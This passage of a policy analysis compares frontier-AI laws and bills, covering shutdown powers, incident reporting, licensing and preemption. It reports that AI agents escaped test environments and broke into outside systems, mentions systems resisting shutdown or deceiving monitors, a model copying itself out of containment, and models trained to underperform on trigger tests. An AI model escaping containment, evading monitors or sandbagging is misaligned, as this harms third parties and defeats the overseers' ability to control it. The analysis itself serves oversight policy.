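The Fable case is clearer, because the secretary couldn't have used the emergency power against Fable, however dangerous the model was. The power begins after a covered incident "has occurred", which means that a system resisted shutdown, hid something from its monitors, pursued a goal its developer or operator didn't intend, or unintentionally caused at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. Amazon's researchers had only found a weakness in the safeguards, which isn't a covered incident.

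### What a shutdown power can correct

The bill would improve on the June order in one respect, by adding checks on the secretary. A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider an order, and the secretary would have five days to answer. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court, and the secretary would have to report to Congress. But these checks would apply only to orders under the bill, so the Commerce Department could still send another export-control letter.

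Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute warns that companies that might otherwise have competed on safety may do only what the government's standard requires. That could happen with any minimum standard. A more immediate problem is that a shutdown order works only if somebody knows which system to shut down. The attack on Hugging Face had been over for a week before OpenAI connected it to its own agents. OpenAI needed to notice sooner what its agents were doing, but the bill wouldn't directly require it to monitor them.

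Excluding tests makes sense because developers deliberately try to make models resist shutdown or deceive their monitors, and they would have a reason to test less if every success counted as an incident. Congress could still exclude a test, but only while its effects stay inside the controlled environment. It could also apply the revenue condition to a company's AI business as a whole. With both changes, the bill would clearly cover the Hugging Face break-in.

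On 26 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended in early January.

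## How can rules keep pace with models that change within months?

The AI Kill Switch Act was still in committee four months after the Hugging Face break-in, and by then OpenAI had replaced GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved. In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general problem, now called Collingridge's dilemma. While a technology is new, governments can easily change its course but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, companies and customers depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

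In *A Moving Target*, Leicht finds the same difficulty in AI. Early signs of a new kind of model are hard to read. The computing power that companies buy, for instance, is a poor guide to what they will build, because the same chips suit almost any method. Nobody could have predicted from chip purchases that developers would turn to models that reason at length before answering. Later signs, such as job losses, are clearer, but they may come only after a sudden jump in ability. Leicht concluded in 2025 that governments didn't yet know enough for comprehensive regulation, though he opposed a moratorium on state AI laws. The break-ins of 2026 weaken his conclusion for some rules, since everyone now knows that developers must contain their tests, but the break-ins don't help anyone choose a compute threshold for 2028.

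### Seven weeks and eighteen months

From February 2024 to June 2026, models that took the lead on Epoch AI's capability index kept it for a median of seven weeks. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that most measures in the draft SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan House bill on frontier models, would take effect only after 18 months. At the same pace, about eleven models would take the lead in that time.

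For some rules, that comparison makes the delay look worse than it is. A duty to keep agents inside their test environment would suit all eleven models equally well. The pace of change matters most for rules that refer to a particular ability, size or training method.

Legislators can draft quickly. The FRONTIER Act, another House bill on frontier models, went from discussion draft to introduced bill in seven weeks, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. But it had not become law by early December, more than four months later. Even after a law passes, the regulator has to hire staff and write standards. A narrower law needs less preparation. The AI Kill Switch Act, for example, would give officials 90 days to write its rules, according to Broadband Breakfast.

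In the meantime, the draft SAFE AI Act would provide an emergency power to halt dangerous models, available almost immediately. Its sponsors say the law is "built to adapt as the technology changes" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

Governments could also slow the technology down. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successors, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Ninety days might be long enough to test one model thoroughly, but setting up a new regulator would take much longer.

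### How the AI Act gained a chapter on models

The EU has already had to revise its AI Act because the technology changed. The European Commission's original proposal, published in April 2021, set rules according to how AI would be used. Software that screened job applicants would face strict duties, while a spam filter would not. A model that could do both tasks, and thousands of others, had no obvious place in the proposal.

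Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, points out that people noticed the gap early. The Future of Life Institute, where he works, warned about it in August 2021, 15 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In November 2021 Slovenia, then chairing the Council of member states, suggested that general-purpose AI might need separate treatment, and France developed the idea in 2022. The member states agreed on some duties for general-purpose systems late that year, just as ChatGPT was becoming famous. In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed several tiers of duties for the underlying models, and negotiators combined the two positions in December.

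The Commission had to add a chapter halfway through drafting. Uuk, who helped shape the provisions, considers this a successful adaptation, but Schrepel (2025), in *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation*, argues it shows that legislators can't predict AI well enough to write rules that will last. He compared eight EU digital laws, including the AI Act, against fourteen measures of adaptability. About three-quarters of the laws required someone to collect data on their effects. Only the Digital Services Act required real-time monitoring, and only for very large platforms. In all eight, only the Commission could start a revision. In Schrepel's view, the laws can detect problems but can't respond to them.

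Uuk and Schrepel mostly discuss different stages of regulation. Uuk's example of adaptation took place during negotiations, when a change required only more negotiation, while Schrepel asks what happens after a law passes. Even the successful adaptation was slow. The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the Commission couldn't enforce them until August 2026, five years after the Future of Life Institute's warning.

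Schrepel is probably too pessimistic when he says ordinary legislation takes years to change such laws. The EU's ban on intimate deepfakes became law less than seven months after the Grok scandal. But legislators were already revising the AI Act, and almost nobody defended the images. An update to a technical threshold would not have public anger behind it, and usually no revision would already be under way.

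### Ways to change a rule after it passes

Schrepel would keep basic principles in the main law and put technical details, such as compute limits, in secondary rules that officials can change more easily. The AI Act delegates this kind of power to the Commission, which can change the compute figure at which it presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Parliament or the member states can veto the change.

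Delegated powers make planning harder. A company that starts designing a model in January may find in June that a new threshold brings it under the law. A regulator could reduce this problem by applying each new threshold only to training that starts, say, three months after the announcement. Delegation also lets unelected officials decide which companies the law covers, so a veto is a sensible check. Officials may also not use the power. By April, the Commission still hadn't committed to updating its compute threshold.

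A code of practice describes in detail how companies can comply with a general duty, and officials can revise it without reopening the law. Companies that sign it get a fairly clear idea of what the regulator expects. Nearly a thousand people and organisations took part in drafting the EU's code for general-purpose models, which came out in July 2025. But signing is voluntary, and according to Uuk, Meta refused and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The companies that a code covers may also help to write it, which gives them influence over their own duties that the public can't easily see.

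An emergency order is the fastest tool. In June, a Commerce Department letter took Claude Fable 5 offline within hours, but customers had no warning, and the government never published the evaluation behind the order. Anthropic's draft bill would make such orders much harder to obtain. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that, to suspend a model, the Commerce Department would have to go to a federal judge and show a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Only certain causes would count, such as a cyberattack. The June jailbreak exposed minor, known flaws, so it would probably not have qualified.

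Anthropic has a stake in that standard, but independent review is valuable whoever proposes it. However, a judge may need days to hear a case, and an attack can be over before then. Congress could let an order take effect immediately and expire after a set period, such as a week, unless a judge extends it.

Legislators can also set dates for reconsidering a law. The AI Act requires the Commission to review its lists of banned and high-risk uses every year, but the Commission decides whether anything needs to change. A sunset clause is stricter because it ends a power on a fixed date. Roll Call reports that a House draft would end the authority of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, three years after enactment. Congress would then have to vote to continue the testing. That makes legislators responsible for the decision, but a deadlocked Congress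 could let that authority lapse just as models were becoming more dangerous.

An outcome-based duty sets the result a company must achieve and leaves the method open. The EU's deepfake ban, for example, requires adequate safeguards without prescribing particular ones, so the same wording will cover image generators that work quite differently from today's. But a company can't be sure in advance that its safeguards are adequate, and judges or regulators end up making decisions that legislators avoided. Broad wording doesn't always handle new technology, either. Leicht notes that even liability law deals more easily with ordinary products than with agents, whose actions are hard to attribute to a particular person.

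Some legislators want rules that take effect automatically when models reach a certain level of ability. Leicht is sceptical because companies couldn't predict an expert panel's decision to trigger a rule, and could train a model to do badly if the trigger were a specific test. Politicians also get little credit for a law with no immediate effect. Schrepel suggests a milder version, in which crossing a set threshold starts a review of the rules. A false alarm would then take up a few weeks of officials' time, and companies would gain less by cheating. He would also let national authorities and civil society groups demand a review.

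### Learning from one incident

All these tools depend on somebody noticing that the rules need to change. Incident reporting can provide evidence that they do. It also connects the two approaches to regulation, because investigators find the cause of one failure and the regulator turns what they learn into a rule for every developer.

Anthropic's models were breaking into real organisations during tests as early as April 2026. In May, OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a software distribution service, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. A breach of an Australian government health portal followed in June, and the attack on Hugging Face in July. If a regulator had learned promptly of the first two incidents, it could have told every developer to check its test environments before July. This assumes the companies knew what their agents had done, so a duty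 to report incidents needs to come with a duty to look for them.

The EU already requires providers of the most capable models to report "serious incidents" without undue delay. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* explains why the meaning of that term is unclear. Legislators wrote the definition with finished products in mind, before they added the chapter on models. The definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of laws protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Only harm to property seems to fit the Hugging Face break-in, but lawyers tend to take "property" here to mean physical objects. On a literal reading, then, OpenAI had no duty to report the break-in.

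Serious cybersecurity breaches also count under the Commission's guidelines and the code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, though neither document binds a court. One of the Commission's examples is a model that copies itself out of a secure environment, and LawAI argues from this that a breach can include an attack by a model as well as an attack on one. That reading fits the purpose of the law much better, because a regulator who never hears about such attacks can't supervise the companies whose models carry them out.

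There is also a dispute about models that a company uses only internally. The AI Act applies to models on the EU market, but the model mainly responsible for the break-in was an internal one that OpenAI didn't intend to release. The EU had a firmer claim to a report on the whole incident because Sol also took part, and OpenAI had released Sol on 9 July, after the incident began but before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems. If OpenAI had released Sol a week later, the damage to Hugging Face would have been the same, but the case for a duty to report would have been weaker. OpenAI told the EU about the break-in but not about RubyGems.

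Similarly, California's SB 53 makes even the theft of a frontier model's weights reportable only if it causes death or injury. LawAI recommends requiring developers to report a list of events that staff can observe, whether or not harm follows, such as an agent bypassing its developer's controls or someone gaining access to unreleased weights. An engineer can much more easily tell that an agent has left its sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain it) than judge whether the escape shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. LawAI would also let the state's emergency office add new categories by regulation, and would apply the duty to all of a frontier developer's models, including those below the compute threshold.

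### Incidents with no single culprit

The AI Act has a separate reporting duty for high-risk systems. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticises the Commission's draft guidelines on this duty for assuming that an incident involves one system failing on one occasion. Its example is pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market, which reacted to one another until prices rose, although no company had told its software to collude.

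Such a case is hard to report. Suppose two sellers' agents take turns setting a price 1 percent above the other's. No single step looks like a failure, but the price doubles after about 70 steps, which takes just over an hour at one step a minute. In each seller's log, the agent is following its instructions, so neither seller has an incident to report, and someone has to see both logs to find the problem.

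The gap is narrower than the number of agents suggests, because one company can report everything if it runs all the agents involved. OpenAI ran all of the about 1,200 agents that communicated during the Hugging Face incident. For the harder cases, where agents come from different companies, Fernández Ashman and colleagues want guidelines that cover harm from interactions and accumulated small events, and a confidential way for users, researchers and whistleblowers to report it. Outside reports would also help with simpler incidents. Hugging Face announced the July attack four days before OpenAI realised that its agents were responsible.

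### Reporting before anyone is hurt

Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes a three-phase system modelled on American rules for aviation, nuclear power and biological research. In the first phase, a developer writes a "national security case" before releasing a frontier model. This is a kind of safety case in which the developer argues from test results that the model doesn't pose an unacceptable threat. An incident is any event that weakens a claim in that argument, even if nobody is hurt.

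In the second phase, the developer notifies a government agency within 24 hours of discovering the incident, and the agency helps contain any harm. In the third, the agency investigates the cause, with access to the model and the developer's records, and can order changes at every relevant company.

Suppose a developer has claimed that its safeguards resist jailbreaks, and a criminal uses a new jailbreak to write deceptive emails to staff at an electricity grid. In Ortega's scenario, the developer reports it after six hours and the agency warns the grid's operator. Investigators later work out how the criminal got past the filter, turn their findings into a set of tests, and require other developers to run those tests before releasing a model.

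Older industries already require reports of events that did no damage:

| Reporting system | Harmless event that someone must report | First notice |
|---|---|---|
| US nuclear power | A fault that could have disabled a backup cooling system, even if nobody needed it | 1 to 24 hours, depending on severity |
| US genetic research | An organism escapes containment and makes nobody ill | Within 24 hours |
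| US aviation | A fire during a flight that injures nobody | Immediately |
| EU AI Act, most capable models | Unclear | Without undue delay |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | A system resists shutdown outside a test | Within 15 days |
| Ortega's proposal | Anything that weakens a claim in the national security case | Within 24 hours |

One advantage of Ortega's definition is that the list of reportable events changes without a new law, because each new model needs a new case with new claims. But a developer who claims less has less to report. Ortega suggests that the agency could review each case before release and insist on certain broad claims.

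The proposal covers only models that the public can use, so it would have missed an attack that began in an internal test, although Ortega accepts that developers could write such cases for internal use too. The agency would also both investigate failures and write the rules, which American aviation keeps separate. After a crash like those of the 737 MAX, such an agency might be slow to blame its own rules. Strong powers don't guarantee speed either. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission introduced new fire rules in 1980, five years after the Browns Ferry plant fire that prompted them.

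### What would near-miss reports need to contain?

A count of near misses is of little use on its own. Suppose a developer runs a million agent tasks, and its monitors record 200 attempts by agents to leave the test environment. A network filter stops 196 of them, and staff stop the other four before the agents reach anyone else's computers. If the law requires developers to report only actual harm, the regulator will not learn of any of these attempts.

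With the full figures, the regulator learns that agents try to escape about once in 5,000 tasks and that the filter fails 2 percent of the time. It also learns that little is known about how reliable the last barrier, the staff, is. Staff caught all four escapes that got past the filter, but if they missed a proportion *p* of escapes, the chance of catching all four would be (1 − *p*)^4. That chance stays above 5 percent until *p* reaches about 53 percent, so staff might be missing half. If the next model tries to escape ten times as often, about 40 attempts will get past the filter, and around 20 could end in a real break-in. A more capable model might also beat the filter more often.

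To make this calculation, a regulator needs the total number of tasks as well as the number of failures. It also needs to know which barriers failed, which one held, and how long staff took to notice. Reports would have to include the model's version, tools and permissions, because a result from one setup may not apply to another. Developers would have to use the same definitions and a format that software can read, or nobody could combine their reports.

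The regulator would still have to compare companies carefully. A developer that reports 200 attempts may have more dangerous agents than one that reports 20, or just better monitors. If officials punish companies for reporting more attempts, companies will learn to monitor their agents less closely. American aviation therefore protects pilots who report honest mistakes, and LawAI suggests a similar safe harbour for AI developers, or at least a promise from the EU to treat companies that report everything as acting in good faith.

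The reports also have to reach other companies. California's law doesn't currently let officials pass them to developers with the same weakness, but LawAI proposes allowing confidential alerts. A regulator could commit in advance to reviewing the rules for all developers within a month if the same kind of barrier fails at two of them.

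## Which approaches do current laws and bills combine?

Legislators now mostly combine regulating models with correcting failures. The frontier AI laws and bills of late 2026 use training compute or company size to determine which developers must comply, require those developers to look for dangerous capabilities, and require reports when something goes wrong. They differ mainly in who checks the developer's work and who can stop a model.

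### Laws in force and a voluntary accord

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission more power over frontier models than any American state has. Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must test them, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks they find, and secure the models against theft. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, order a provider to reduce a risk and, if necessary, restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market. But providers don't need approval before release, so the Commission has to find a problem before it can act.

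California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, though they choose their own risk thresholds. The state can fine a developer but can't stop a release. Other governments in the United States and abroad are likely to learn from how California carries out the law (Ziosi, 2026, *Trust but Verify*). New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. Illinois has a closely related statute, SB 315.

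The federal government has only a voluntary accord, which President Trump and the heads of six companies signed in September. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that the accord relies largely on internal and external auditors to assess safety. The White House's Super Intelligence Force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire the external auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. The accord provides no penalty for missing that deadline, although companies might hesitate to anger the administration after the Fable 5 order in June.

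The table compares these rules with two federal proposals, neither of which is law.

| Rule | Who must comply | Testing duty | Who checks | Power to block | Incident reports | Penalties | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of models with systemic risk | Test each model, including with simulated attacks | The provider; the Commission can run its own tests | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model | Serious incidents, without undue delay | Up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties in August 2025, enforcement in August 2026 |
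| California's SB 53 | Developers above a compute threshold; most duties fall on large ones | Assess catastrophic risk under the developer's own framework | The developer | None | Usually within 15 days | Up to $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Similar to California's | The developer | None | Within 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | January 2027 |
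| White House accord | The six companies that signed | Safety assessments | Internal and external auditors | None | No enforceable duty | None | Signed in September 2026; external auditors due by 31 December |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Developers above a compute threshold, with more duties for larger ones | Assess dangerous capabilities against the developer's own thresholds | Outside assessors and auditors, plus licensed verifiers for the largest developers | Commerce secretary, by emergency order | Loss of control, stolen weights and other critical incidents | Up to $1 million a day per violation, or $10 million for breaking an emergency order | Mostly a year after enactment |
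| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Frontier developers | Evaluations under a new regulator | Evaluators from outside the company | Emergency power | Required | Civil penalties | Mostly 18 months after enactment |

All the penalties in the table go to governments, so a victim would still need an ordinary lawsuit to recover losses. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes two bills that would make developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking incidents. One comes from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, the other from Representative Lori Trahan. Either bill might have given Hugging Face a clearer claim against OpenAI.

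### Approval before release

Some members of Congress want the government to decide whether a developer may release a model. Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal proposed a version of this in 2025. Their bill would have required developers to submit the most powerful models to the Department of Energy for testing before release and to hand over code, training data and weights on request, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

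Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which he unveiled in the week ending 4 December, would create a full licensing system, requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues write that this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

The administration's official policy is voluntary. Under Trump's executive order of 2 June, developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The order explicitly doesn't authorise compulsory licensing, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Ten days later, however, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give foreigners access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A licensing statute would be stricter than the executive order, but it could at least set out in advance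 which models need approval and how developers can get it.

A bipartisan House bill, the American AI Security Act, would put a time limit on the government's decision. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on 10 November, and it is before two committees. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to a model before first releasing it, and again before deploying a substantially modified version. The agency would have 30 days, and possibly 30 more, to look for abilities that could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations, but could go ahead if the government missed the deadline.

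That deadline protects companies from a slow agency, but it also means an understaffed agency could let a dangerous model through by not finishing the review in time.

Approval before release would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, because it began in an internal test. A licensing law would therefore also need to set rules for how developers contain models during training and testing.

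### A power to stop models later

The FRONTIER Act would let developers release models without approval but allow the government to suspend them. Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July, and the House referred it to two committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Trahan has since been rewriting it, possibly without Obernolte, who had not yet accepted the changes as of *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The new version would widen incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build their successors. Trahan published a summary on 19 November but has not yet published the full text, so apart from these changes, the details here come from the July version.

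Critics are nearly right that the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) contains no binding federal safety standards. It would require the Commerce Department to set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks within 180 days and review them every year. A large developer would have to follow its own framework and pay for a yearly audit. But the developer would identify the thresholds at which a capability becomes dangerous. Officials could require every framework to include a threshold for biological weapons, and two developers could still set it at different levels.

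In September a coalition led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked the Senate to let the government, instead of the companies, set mandatory standards. Government standards would make it easier to compare developers and harder for a developer to relax its threshold when a rival catches up. But the government would have to know where to set the threshold, and a mistake would affect every developer at once.

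FRONTIER's emergency power is more specific. It would let the Commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. That means a present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only with a new finding. The developer could request a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge it in court.

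The secretary would also have to state what the developer must do to end the restrictions. Four members of Congress had to ask for that information after the Fable order. A secretary could still repeat the 18-day Fable suspension under a provisional order, without ever making the written finding that a final order requires.

Anthropic's draft bill would reverse the sequence by requiring the Commerce Department to persuade a federal judge before a suspension began. All other federal agencies would lose the power to suspend a model, according to Baker Botts. The draft is private and nobody has introduced it. CNA reports that Charlie Bullock of LawAI called it "pretty reasonable" but weaker than FRONTIER. A judge could have prevented the Fable order if the government's evidence was as weak as Anthropic says, but court review might be too slow in a real attack.

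The SAFE AI Act, from Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, is a discussion draft, and Beyer says the sponsors are still asking experts for comments on it. Jacobs's office says the bill would combine safety frameworks, outside checks and incident reporting with an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Senator Mark Warner has proposed a different bill with the same name.

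### A new agency or an independent body

MONITOR, FRONTIER and the SAFE AI Act would all put a new regulator inside the Commerce Department. That is quicker than creating an agency from nothing, but the department must also promote American business. Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in the 1970s partly because the commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

Dario Amodei has suggested an agency modelled on the aviation regulator, which would separate the two jobs. On 30 November he published a fuller outline of possible legislation, which Common Dreams summarises. Developers would have to assess a model's risks before training it or using it internally, and evaluators with "employee-like access" would work inside the company. The government could block a model that failed independent tests. Developers would have to meet safety thresholds before making their models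 more capable, which would limit the pace of progress as well as the release of particular models.

Demis Hassabis's plan would have an independent body test AI models before release. It could probably hire specialists faster than a government department and pay them more. But if the industry paid for it, the body would depend on the companies it tested, much as the Boeing employees who checked designs for the aviation regulator depended on Boeing.

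Representative Pramila Jayapal would go much further and license the companies themselves. Her framework, modeled on the oversight of national banks, would require any AI company worth at least $1 billion to have Congress approve its charter every ten years. A new authority would charter smaller companies and oversee companies of every size, and executives would certify their company's safety every quarter under penalty of perjury. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) notes that the framework doesn't define "AI company". A bank that writes its own fraud-detection software might count as one. Requiring a vote in Congress for each large company would also let politicians reward friends and punish critics.

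### One model under three sets of rules

Suppose a company earns $8 billion a year and has spent $15 billion on AI in three years. In January, it starts training a model with enough compute to pass every threshold. Its staff begin using the model in March, and the company releases it in May. In July, during an internal test, agents running on the model escape and break into a payroll firm's computers. The damage comes to $30 million, and nobody is hurt. The table assumes that FRONTIER has become law and that all its duties have begun.

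| Stage | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | FRONTIER Act (July text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, January | The company notifies the Commission within two weeks of expecting to pass the compute threshold | The company's published safety framework applies | The framework applies, and a licensed verifier can ask for the company's records at any time |
| Internal use, March | Coverage is disputed, because the model isn't on the market | The company sends the state summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | The framework must explain how the company decided to use the model internally |
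| Release, May | The company must have tested the model and reduced serious risks | The company publishes a report on the model | The company publishes a report on the model |
| Break-in, July | Probably reportable; the Commission can demand changes or restrict the model | Reportable only if the model deceived the company to get round its controls | Reportable as a loss of control; the secretary can suspend the model only if catastrophe is imminent |

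All three sets of rules would let the company release the model in May without permission. They differ mainly in how they treat the break-in in July. The company might never tell Californian officials about it, because it caused no death or injury. FRONTIER would require a report whatever the damage, which is an improvement.

Stopping the model would be harder, because a $30 million loss is only 3 percent of FRONTIER's $1 billion threshold. The secretary would need evidence that the next break-in could be far worse. The Commission could act on weaker evidence, since the AI Act has no such threshold for ordering a provider to reduce a serious risk.

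If the agents had escaped in April, before the release, the EU would have a weaker claim to a report. The duties under SB 53 and FRONTIER would stay the same, because both cover internal use.

### Would the rules protect the largest companies?

Complicated rules can help large companies by making it expensive to compete with them. A September paper from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, warns of "regulatory moats", according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). This risk makes it reasonable to be suspicious when Anthropic drafts a bill and OpenAI endorses FRONTIER.

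FRONTIER deals with the problem by giving smaller developers fewer duties. A start-up that trains a frontier model would have to publish a report on it and disclose critical incidents, but only developers that have spent at least $1 billion in three years would need a yearly audit. If the audit cost $5 million, it would take a tenth of the budget of a start-up that spends $50 million a year on AI. For developers above the threshold, which spend an average of at least $333 million a year, it would take at most 1.5 percent.

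The exemptions could become too generous. FRONTIER would let officials raise its thresholds for compute, revenue and spending but not lower them. As training becomes more efficient, dangerous models will take less compute and money to train, and officials would have to ask Congress for a new law to cover them. It would be better to let officials lower the thresholds too.

The same paper objects that industry proposals mostly cover catastrophic risk and may miss harms to civil rights and liberties. None of FRONTIER's catastrophe rules would help someone who lost a job because of biased hiring software. That seems acceptable as long as other laws deal with such cases, so it matters what a federal law leaves to the states.

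### Can anyone judge the evidence?

FRONTIER's licensed verifiers would have to decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model will bring $20 billion in benefits, and the worst plausible disaster would cost $10 trillion. The model passes only if the chance of disaster is below 1 in 500, but no existing test can tell a chance of 1 in 5,000 from one of 1 in 50. Oddly, the rule would also allow a model with ten times the benefits to be ten times as dangerous.

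Supporters have a good answer to the complaint that the science is too weak for regulation. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, says in a statement published by Capitol Releases that writing perfect rules in advance won't work because AI changes too fast. He wants verifiers to compete and to answer for real-world results. Under the July text, verifiers would have to explain how their methods will keep up with new models, and Commerce would have to revoke the licence of any verifier whose methods became obsolete. These requirements suit an immature science better than a fixed list of tests, though they don't make the benefit calculation more reliable.

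Competition could also lead verifiers to please the developers who hire them. Anthropic's draft would let developers pay evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result, but an evaluator might still worry about losing next year's contract. FRONTIER would discourage this favoritism by taking away a verifier's licence if a model it had verified turned out to lack adequate protection, unless the verifier had found the weakness and the developer had ignored its recommended repair. Congress's audit office would also report each year on whether the verifiers were independent.

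Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology says outside testers can't change a company's behaviour without other tools. FRONTIER's verifiers would have to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Commerce secretary within 72 hours, and would need a procedure for prescribing corrections to lesser problems. These requirements answer part of her objection, but a company that refused to make a correction would still have to face a real penalty.

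### Scarce experts

Governments have few people who can evaluate a frontier model, and those people could earn much more at the companies they would regulate. Gottheimer replies that private testers can't replace the government because they lack the capacity and the security clearances. For instance, testing whether a model can help with nuclear weapons may require secrets that ordinary auditors aren't allowed to see.

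How many experts an agency needs depends heavily on what it has to review. Suppose ten developers each release one new model a year, and a team takes 30 days to review a model. One team can handle all ten. If each developer also makes a "substantial modification" every month, the agency has 130 reviews a year and needs eleven teams. Under an approval law that let models through when a deadline passed, an agency with only one team would check very few changes, while an agency with all eleven could check most of them.

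FRONTIER reduces the burden by assigning routine work to private verifiers and reserving emergency decisions for officials. Officials would still need enough expertise to recognise a bad verifier. A small government team that reviews only new models seems the better choice for secret weapons tests.

### One federal rule or fifty state ones?

Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, argues that differing state laws burden companies operating nationwide, especially small ones. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Schruers gave an example at a December debate: online safety laws that require websites to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they can use to do it. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, also calls a patchwork of state rules costly and confusing and wants a federal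 law to replace it.

Schruers's group estimates that overriding state AI laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue the group expects from faster AI adoption, based on its own assumptions. The estimate is of little use for judging the cost of complying with SB 53 or the RAISE Act, which apply to only a few companies and require much the same documents.

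The opposite danger is that Congress replaces state laws with something weaker. The Great American AI Act, a House draft from June, would block state laws on model development for three years. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework proposed on frontier safety but thought this clause made it harmful overall. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, said of a three-year block that "three years is a lifetime in AI". In February, the White House called his state bill on frontier models "unfixable", and it later died in the Utah Senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

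Fiefia would let the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, while states keep control of deepfakes, fraud and children's safety. The July version of FRONTIER follows roughly this division, in which the federal government regulates capability and states continue to correct particular harms. It would stop states from adding duties for developers on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, but let them regulate how people deploy and use AI.

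Trahan's November revision would also keep state laws on catastrophic risk if they protect people better than the federal law does. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) raises the question of who would decide this. A 24-hour state deadline for reporting an incident is clearly stricter than a 72-hour federal deadline. It is harder to compare a state law that requires developers to publish their full audits with a federal law that lets them remove security details, because full audits would inform attackers as well as the public. Congress could avoid many of these disputes by naming the state laws it means to keep.

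None of these federal bills is likely to pass before the current Congress ends in early January, so sponsors will have to reintroduce them in the next one. Democrats will then hold 56 Senate seats and at least 259 House seats, by Lau and colleagues' count. If all of them voted for a bill, it would still need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, or 11 Republican senators and up to 31 House Republicans to override a Trump veto. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin expects a strong standalone law to have difficulty winning veto-proof majorities, but sees signs that incident reporting, whistleblower protections and kill switches could win them.
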